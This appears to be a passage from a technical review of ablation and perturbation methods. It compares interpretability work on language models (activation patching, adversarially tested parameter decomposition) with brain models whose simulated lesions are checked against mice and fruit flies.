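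Feucht and colleagues distinguished these by patching. When they moved the internal result of "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they moved the result of the August question into an addition prompt, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114. They also found that the neurons form clusters, each tracking the sum on a repeating scale. A scale that repeats every 2 distinguishes odd from even, and one that repeats every 10 gives the last digit. None of the scales they found matched the twelve-month cycle.

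This explanation led to the discovery that when the model gives the wrong month, it has often added correctly and then made a mistake converting the sum to a month. It gets "twenty months after October" wrong, for example, where the correct sum is 30. In 63% of patches from wrongly answered month questions, the model had already computed the correct sum. Measuring accuracy after ablation could not have separated the addition from the conversion.

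### Dividing the weights after training

Neurons may not be the right units either, since one neuron can take part in several computations and one computation can be spread over many neurons or attention heads. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, try to find better units by dividing a finished model's weights. They write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, called subcomponents:

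$$W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^\top.$$

Each subcomponent measures how far the incoming activity points in one direction, $v_c$, and writes a proportional amount in another direction, $u_c$. A matrix can be split like this in infinitely many ways, so the method chooses among them using a criterion based on ablation.

A second network assigns every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. The method multiplies each subcomponent by a number $m_c$ between $g_c$ and 1. A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays fully on, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere from fully off to fully on. The division is trained so that few subcomponents are important at any position and the model's predictions stay the same whatever values of $m_c$ the unimportant ones are given. An earlier version, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), chose the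 values of $m_c$ at random. Bushnaq and colleagues also use an adversary that searches for the most damaging combination.

Allowing every combination of ablations avoids some of the problems with single ablations. If two parts cancel, removing both doesn't change the output but removing only one does, so both count as important. If either of two parts is enough on its own, as in the toy function with $a = b = 1$, switching both off would change the output. The method therefore has to mark at least one of them as important, but the criterion doesn't determine which.

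Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They provided 38,912 subcomponents, of which the model used about 10,000 overall and an average of 205 at each position. When they repeated the training with between half and four times as many subcomponents, the number in use stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the method finds divisions that exist in the model, rather than splitting it into as many pieces as there are subcomponents available.

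Some of these units cross architectural boundaries. Several attention heads in one layer attend to recent words, and a single pair of subcomponents accounts for much of this behaviour in all of them. Removing one of the pair sharply reduced attention to recent words. Because the mechanism is spread across several heads, ablating one head at a time would have removed only a fraction of it.

A small circuit can also fail against the adversary. The model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "The princess lost". With all but six subcomponents switched off, the probability rose to 0.895, so those six would usually count as an excellent circuit. But when the adversary could switch the others partly on, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit trained to withstand this interference needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability still fell to 0.443. In the LessWrong post announcing the work,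 the researchers write that this casts doubt on most other methods for finding subnetworks. The doubt would also apply to the circuits in weight-sparse transformers, which Gao and colleagues tested with everything else fixed at its average.

The doubt is reasonable, but the adversarial test may be too strict. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an adversary can combine small amounts of noise from many unused parts into a large disturbance that would never arise in practice. They do not know how much resistance to require. Their own decomposition is only moderately resistant, with a divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40 after 320 steps. It is also incomplete, since keeping only the subcomponents with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94 nats, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

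Two small experiments suggest that the subcomponents could support selective interventions. In the first, removing two subcomponents together reduced the probability the model gave to ">" after "< u , v" from 0.547 to 0.046. The model still mostly predicted closing symbols, but of the wrong kind. In the second, Bushnaq and colleagues rewrote one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces. They describe this task as cherry-picked, and ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer off-target effects. They have not tested whether removing groups of subcomponents harms one domain and spares others, as Han and colleagues did with neurons.

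The method also relies on different mechanisms being active at different times. In the discussion of the LessWrong post, one of the researchers says that many circuits in the same layer would be hard to separate if the model used all of them on every word. The team can trace which subcomponents influence one another on a given prompt, but they have not yet worked out the calculations that connect them. The decomposition therefore provides better-defined parts but does not fully explain how they compute an answer.

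## Brain models whose simulated perturbations can be checked

Silencing part of a brain model produces a prediction that researchers can check in an animal or in a simulated circuit with known wiring, which is not true of most ablations of language models.

If silencing a brain area disrupts several behaviours in a real mouse, a model in which silencing that area disrupts only one is wrong, even if the model's ablations are easy to interpret. Separating the pathways of a brain model therefore helps only if the same pathways are separate in the brain.

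### Two circuits with the same activity

Sourmpis and colleagues support their example of areas A and B, which are always active or quiet together, with a short calculation. In a feedforward circuit, an outside input activates A with probability $p_0$, and A always activates B. In a recurrent circuit, each area has its own input, which arrives with probability $p_1$, and each area always activates the other. Both areas are then active whenever at least one input arrives, which has probability

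$$2p_1 - p_1^2.$$

If $p_1 = 1 - \sqrt{1 - p_0}$, this equals $p_0$, and no number of recorded trials can distinguish the two circuits. Silencing B does distinguish them. With $p_0 = 0.5$, for example, A stays active on 50% of trials in the feedforward circuit but on only about 29% ($p_1 \approx 0.29$) in the recurrent one.

They then built two reference circuits to stand in for the brain. Each has 250 spiking neurons in area A and 250 in area B. Four-fifths of the neurons are excitatory, meaning they make their targets more active, and the rest are inhibitory. Only the second circuit has connections from B back to A. Sourmpis and colleagues adjusted the weights until each neuron had almost the same average activity in both circuits, and both circuits responded to a stimulus on about half of the trials. A trial counted as a response, or hit, if the average firing rate in A rose above 8 spikes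 per second.

They used 1,000 trials from each circuit to train recurrent networks and another 1,000 to test them. Each network had 500 units, matched one-to-one to the circuit's neurons, and had to infer from the activity alone whether B sent signals back to A. In the generic version, any unit could connect to any other with a weight of either sign. In the biologically constrained version, units instead fired discrete spikes, and each unit either excited all its targets or inhibited all of them, a rule called Dale's law. Inhibitory units could connect only within their own area, and training penalised connections between areas to keep them sparse.

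Local inhibition and sparse connections between areas are forms of separation because they restrict which signals can cross from one area to the other. Dale's law restricts the sign of a connection rather than its route.

### A good fit and a bad prediction

Sourmpis and colleagues trained the networks without perturbations to match each neuron's average activity and the range of activity in each area from trial to trial. They then injected current for 40 milliseconds around the time of the stimulus, either into B's inhibitory units to silence the area or into its excitatory units to activate it.

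Silencing B made every trial a hit in the generic networks. In the reference circuits, it left the hit rate unchanged in those without feedback and lowered it by 3 percentage points in those with feedback. This mismatch is the main source of the gap in average error mentioned earlier (48.5 points against 7).

However, the hit rate is a weak test of whether the constrained networks had learned the feedback. Predicting no change from silencing B would have been off by only 0 and 3 points in the two circuits, so the low average error mostly shows that the constrained networks avoided large errors. The table gives a more informative measure, the distance between the network and the reference circuit in how activity in A unfolds on single trials (lower is better). It covers normal trials and perturbations of B, for the circuits without and with feedback.

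| Network | Normal, no feedback | Normal, feedback | Perturbed, no feedback | Perturbed, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four constraints | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Generic | 0.16 | 0.17 | 1.15 | 1.22 |
| Without Dale's law | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 2.21 |
| Without local inhibition | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 1.19 |
| Without sparse connections between areas | 0.20 | 0.19 | 1.37 | 0.19 |
| Without spikes | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

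All six versions score between 0.16 and 0.20 on normal trials, but between 0.19 and 2.21 on perturbed trials. A researcher who chose the network that best fit normal activity would have picked the generic one, which was among the worst on perturbed trials.

### Which constraints helped

Dale's law made the clearest difference. Without it, the distance on perturbed trials rose from 0.25 to 0.86 for one circuit and from 0.28 to 2.21 for the other, and the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in either case. This is because a unit matched to an inhibitory neuron can have positive weights in a network without Dale's law, so exciting it may activate the units it should inhibit.

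Letting inhibitory units connect to the other area also made the predictions worse. This comparison is the study's closest test of separation by itself, because the two versions differ only in those connections and fit normal trials about equally well. With the connections, current injected into B's inhibitory units directly suppresses A, which does not happen in the reference circuits. The intervals are wide enough to overlap for each circuit, because the researchers trained only three to six networks of each kind.

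The effect of sparse connections depended on the circuit. Without the penalty on connections between areas, the distance rose to 1.37 for the circuit with no feedback, but the uncertainty (±1.42) was larger than the estimate. The circuit with feedback showed no benefit from the penalty. It makes sense that the penalty would help most where some of those connections should be absent. Spiking made no significant difference overall.

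Sourmpis and colleagues also looked for direct evidence that the networks had recovered the wiring. In a circuit with feedback, activating B causes an early rise in A's activity. All four constraints, including spikes and sparsity, appeared to help the fitted networks show this rise only when it should occur. The researchers describe this result as subtle and probably less reproducible than the others.

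They tested the full version, the generic version and four versions with one constraint removed from each. These cover 6 of the 16 possible combinations, too few to show how the constraints interact. Removing Dale's law alone gave a higher average distance than removing all four constraints, but the estimates are too uncertain to say whether the difference is real.

The constrained networks also have an advantage because they follow the same rules for spiking and local inhibition as the reference circuits. All the fitted networks took their settings, other than the recurrent connections, directly from the reference circuits, which would not be possible with a real brain.

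*Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) describes a related test on a simulated zebrafish with a known circuit. The researchers gave one model a mask showing which connections could exist from one population of neurons to another, but not how strong they were. This model recovered the sign of the actual connections and the pattern of their strengths, while a model without the mask largely missed them and relied on false connections within the receiving population. When the researchers pushed both models into an extreme state and let them settle, the model without the mask oscillated in a way the known circuit did not. These results come from the best model found under each condition, so they do not show how reliably a mask would help.

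### The test on mice

For the test on real data, Sourmpis and colleagues used existing recordings from 18 mice. On half of the trials, a device moved one of the mouse's whiskers. After a one-second delay, a sound signalled that the mouse could lick for water, which it received only if the whisker had moved. The researchers modelled six areas of the cortex with 250 neurons each, combining neurons from different sessions and animals into one network. They also trained the network to reproduce the mouse's jaw movements, from which a separate classifier could determine whether the mouse had licked.

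In other sessions, the experimenters had used light to silence one area at a time, around the whisker movement, during the delay or while the mouse was responding. They recorded only behaviour, so the comparison covers how often the mouse licked but not activity in the other areas.

The constrained networks' predictions of the change in licking were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for the generic networks ($p = 0.014$). The generic networks again fitted normal activity better, with a distance of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for the constrained networks. Dale's law and local inhibition again accounted for most of the improvement. Spikes helped slightly, and sparse connections between areas did not help.

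The advantage is much smaller than in the simulated circuits, and an error of 16 points is hard to judge without knowing the error from predicting no change. The researchers did not train the networks on the perturbation data, but they chose the strength of the simulated light to match the recorded lick rates as closely as possible. If they tuned it only for the constrained networks, the comparison slightly favours those networks.

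The errors also varied by area. The constrained networks accurately predicted the effect of silencing the area that first receives whisker signals and two motor areas involved in licking. They underestimated the effect of silencing the other three areas, possibly because the fitted networks can route signals around those areas more easily than a mouse's brain can.

A model that predicts perturbations well could help experimenters choose which neurons to stimulate. For a small added current $\Delta u_i^t$ to neuron $i$ at time $t$, the change in total jaw movement $Y$ is approximately

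$$\Delta Y \approx \sum_{i,t} \frac{dY}{du_i^t}\, \Delta u_i^t.$$

The derivatives are quick to calculate in the model, whereas measuring them in an animal would take dozens of trials for each group of neurons at each moment. Sourmpis and colleagues used them to select 20 neurons at a time, and stimulating those neurons for 100 milliseconds increased or decreased the movement as predicted. They also tried a version that could run during an experiment, but they used a second fitted network in place of the mouse, so nobody has yet tested it on an animal.

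### Silencing a prefrontal model at different moments

In *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, the effect of silencing model neurons fitted to the medial prefrontal cortex depended on timing. Mice heard two tones, each high or low and followed by a one-second delay, and then had to lick if the tones matched. The researchers recorded 515 neurons in this area and summarised each with 16 numbers, which were its average activity in four periods of the task for each of the four possible pairs of tones.

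A clustering algorithm sorted the neurons into four groups. One group, which the researchers call the putative stimulus cluster, distinguished high from low tones while they were playing. Another, the putative memory cluster, represented the first tone during the first delay and the upcoming decision about whether to lick during the second.

They then trained recurrent networks of 450 units to do the task, and trained 389 of those units to also reproduce the recorded activity of neurons in the two clusters, leaving the other 61 free. A unit belongs to a cluster because of when it is active and what its activity represents. Nothing restricted the connections, so the clusters are not separate pathways by design.

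Silencing the stimulus cluster while either tone was playing impaired performance, but silencing it late in either delay did not. For the memory cluster, the timing was reversed. An ablation lasting the whole trial would have shown that the network needs both clusters, but not when it needs each one. Cutting the connections from the stimulus cluster to the memory cluster while a tone was playing also impaired performance, which suggests that the information passes between them during the tone. In Béna and Goodman's two-module digit networks, the information a module carried also depended on when they measured it.

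Part of this result follows from the training. If a unit has learned to carry information only during the tones, silencing it at another time is unlikely to do much harm. But the network could have used the free units to remember the tones, and silencing the memory cluster caused damage, which shows that the free units alone were not enough.

It is unclear which cluster is larger, because the paper's methods give the stimulus cluster 312 units and the memory cluster 77, while a figure caption gives the reverse. Either way, one lesion removes about four times as many units as the other, so comparing how much damage they do would be misleading. The timing result is more trustworthy because it comes from silencing the same cluster at different stages.

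The researchers also used light to silence the prefrontal cortex in three mice at six moments in the task, and accuracy fell each time. This is compatible with the model, in which at least one cluster matters at most stages, but it does not test the model's specific predictions, because the light affected all the clusters at once. The main prediction is that silencing only the memory cluster during a tone would not reduce accuracy. Neurons from different clusters are intermingled, so testing this would require a method such as holographic stimulation, which can direct light at individually chosen neurons.

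Recordings from a brain are a weaker check on a simulated lesion than a lesion in a real brain. Aquino, Kim and Rungratsameetaweemana (2026, *Disinhibitory signaling enables flexible coding of top-down information in cortical networks*) trained networks obeying Dale's law on a similar matching task, in which a cue indicated whether to respond positively to a match or to a mismatch. Lesions showed that the networks needed connections between inhibitory units. In recordings from the mouse visual cortex, inhibitory neurons also changed their activity with the task in a comparable way. This similarity makes the mechanism more plausible, but the two reference circuits show that similar activity can come from different wiring. Only silencing the equivalent connections in a mouse would show whether its visual cortex depends on them.

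### Knockout training in the fruit fly

All these models leave perturbation data out of training. In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) instead trained a model directly on perturbations of male fruit flies courting females.

The fly's visual system has a natural bottleneck between the optic lobes, which process images, and the central brain. Most of the signals studied cross it through 57 known types of neuron, called LC and LPLC neurons. Each type sends its output to its own small region, an optic glomerulus, so the types look like separate channels. Earlier researchers had linked some of them to particular behaviours. For example, one type responds to looming objects and triggers an escape, and another helps a male follow a female.

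Cowley and colleagues used genetic methods to silence these types in 23 groups of males, almost always one type per group. They recorded 459 courting pairs, including 75 in which no type was silenced. In their model, a vision network processes the last ten images the male would have seen, covering about 300 milliseconds. Its output passes through a bottleneck of 23 units, one for each silenced group. A decision network then predicts three aspects of the male's movement and three kinds of song.

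They call their method knockout training. When the network trains on a male with type $k$ silenced, it predicts his behaviour as

$$\hat{y} = D\big(m^{(k)} \odot B(x)\big).$$

Here $x$ is the sequence of images, $B(x)$ is the list of activities of the 23 units, and $D$ is the decision network. The mask $m^{(k)}$ is a list of ones with a zero in position $k$, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. For males with nothing silenced, the mask contains only ones.

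Suppose only the LPLC1 neurons carry information about the female's apparent size, and males use this information to adjust their speed. Males without working LPLC1 neurons would not adjust their speed to her size. The network's LPLC1 unit is turned off when it trains on data from these males. If another unit also carried information about her size, the network would wrongly predict that these males' speed depends on her size, and training would reduce that unit's influence. Training on the other males, who do respond to her size, would make the LPLC1 unit carry the information.

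The method fails when silencing a neuron type has no noticeable effect on behaviour, because nothing then links the model's unit to those neurons. It also cannot identify a type that nobody silenced. In a simulation with 16 hidden units, Cowley and colleagues silenced only eight, and the method recovered the activity of most of those eight and none of the others.

### What the fly model had not seen

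For each silenced group and the control males, Cowley and colleagues held out 15 minutes of behaviour for testing, in randomly chosen three-second windows. These windows came from the same flies and the same kinds of silencing as the training data, so the test measures whether the network can predict new moments under familiar perturbations. Sourmpis and colleagues instead tested their networks only on perturbations that were not in the training data.

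The model did predict average differences in behaviour between the silenced groups. As controls, Cowley and colleagues trained the same network on the same data, either with no units knocked out or with a randomly chosen unit knocked out. The knockout-trained network predicted forward speed significantly better than the random-knockout control in eight of ten training runs, and better than the no-knockout control in five. The controls could still do fairly well because silencing a cell type also changes what the male sees. If he stops chasing the female, she looks smaller, and any network that has learned how males respond to a distant female will predict less song.

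Activity recordings provide a stricter test, because the network was never trained on neural activity. Cowley and colleagues showed stimuli to other males and recorded from five of the silenced types. When the stimuli simulated a female's movements, each unit's activity predicted that of its matching neurons with an average $R^2$ of about 0.35, after correction for noise in the recordings ($R^2$ is 1 for a perfect prediction). This was better than either control. However, this result comes from the best of ten training runs, which the researchers chose partly for its match to these recordings. They also used the recordings to fit a simple filter that accounts for the calcium signal's slow response.

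A more convincing test would use combinations of silenced types that played no part in training, since the model makes a prediction for any set of units. Withholding a single type would not work, because training would then not link its unit to the real neurons. The 23 silenced groups form 253 possible pairs, and comparing the model's predictions for even a few of them with results from real flies would show whether the model captures how the types work together. Cowley and colleagues suggest such experiments but did not run them.

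### Separate channels with shared jobs

Cowley and colleagues concluded that most of the modelled types contribute to several behaviours, and that each behaviour depends on several types, even though the fly's channels appear separate. The first evidence came from real flies. Blind males stayed 4.8 mm further from the female than sighted males did, while silencing any one type increased the distance by at most about 1.0 mm. Silencing some types made males chase more closely.

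Inactivating one unit at a time made little or no difference to how well the model predicted the behaviour of normal males. Cowley and colleagues therefore inactivated units cumulatively, at each step choosing the one whose loss harmed the predictions least. They set each inactivated unit to its mean activity, rather than to zero as in training. In one test, where only the simulated female's size varied, inactivating ten units left the predicted forward speed unchanged, but inactivating the other 13 instead changed it greatly.

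A wiring diagram of a female fly's brain suggests why the channels share functions. About 60% of the neuron types that send signals to the LC and LPLC types connect to at least two of them, and about 56% of the neuron types that receive their signals receive them from at least two. Many of the channels also connect directly to one another. The retinal model that Liu and colleagues studied had a similar problem, since its strongest opposing paths ran through the same cell types.

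The model may exaggerate how widely functions are shared among neuron types. All its visual information passes through 23 units, so some of the functions it assigns to them may belong to types that nobody silenced. Adding spare units for the missing types did not improve its predictions, and with too many spare units the network tended not to use the ones it was supposed to identify. The units in the bottleneck also have no connections to one another, so if silencing one type in a real fly changes the activity of another, the model has to attribute the whole effect to the silenced type.

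### Anatomy, perturbation data or both

In the fly model, anatomy justifies a bottleneck with one unit for each neuron type, but does not determine what any unit does. The 23 units are interchangeable before training, and Cowley and colleagues matched them to the silenced types in numerical order. A unit comes to represent LC10a neurons only because it is off whenever the network trains on males without working LC10a neurons. Interchange intervention training is similar, but uses a program written by a researcher in place of the fly. Using flies has the advantage that the researcher does not decide the right answer.

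The cortical models label each unit with an area and a cell type, both taken from anatomy. In the mice, researchers inferred the cell type from the shape of the neuron's electrical spikes. A label has no effect by itself, and the generic networks, which also had units matched to inhibitory neurons, failed because nothing required those units to inhibit. Anatomy made perturbations more predictable when it restricted what a unit could do and where it could send signals. The labels of the prefrontal clusters come only from recorded activity, not anatomy, and no experiment has yet silenced the clusters separately in an animal.

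Combining knockout data with the fly's wiring diagram would address a weakness in each. When Cowley and colleagues used a weighted combination of all 23 units to predict each type's recorded activity, $R^2$ on new data rose from about 0.35 to 0.65. The network therefore contained much of the right information, but knockout training had not put all of it in the right units. They propose using the wiring diagram to limit the inputs each unit can use. Knockout data would then determine each unit's effect on behaviour, and the model could still be tested on combinations of silenced types.
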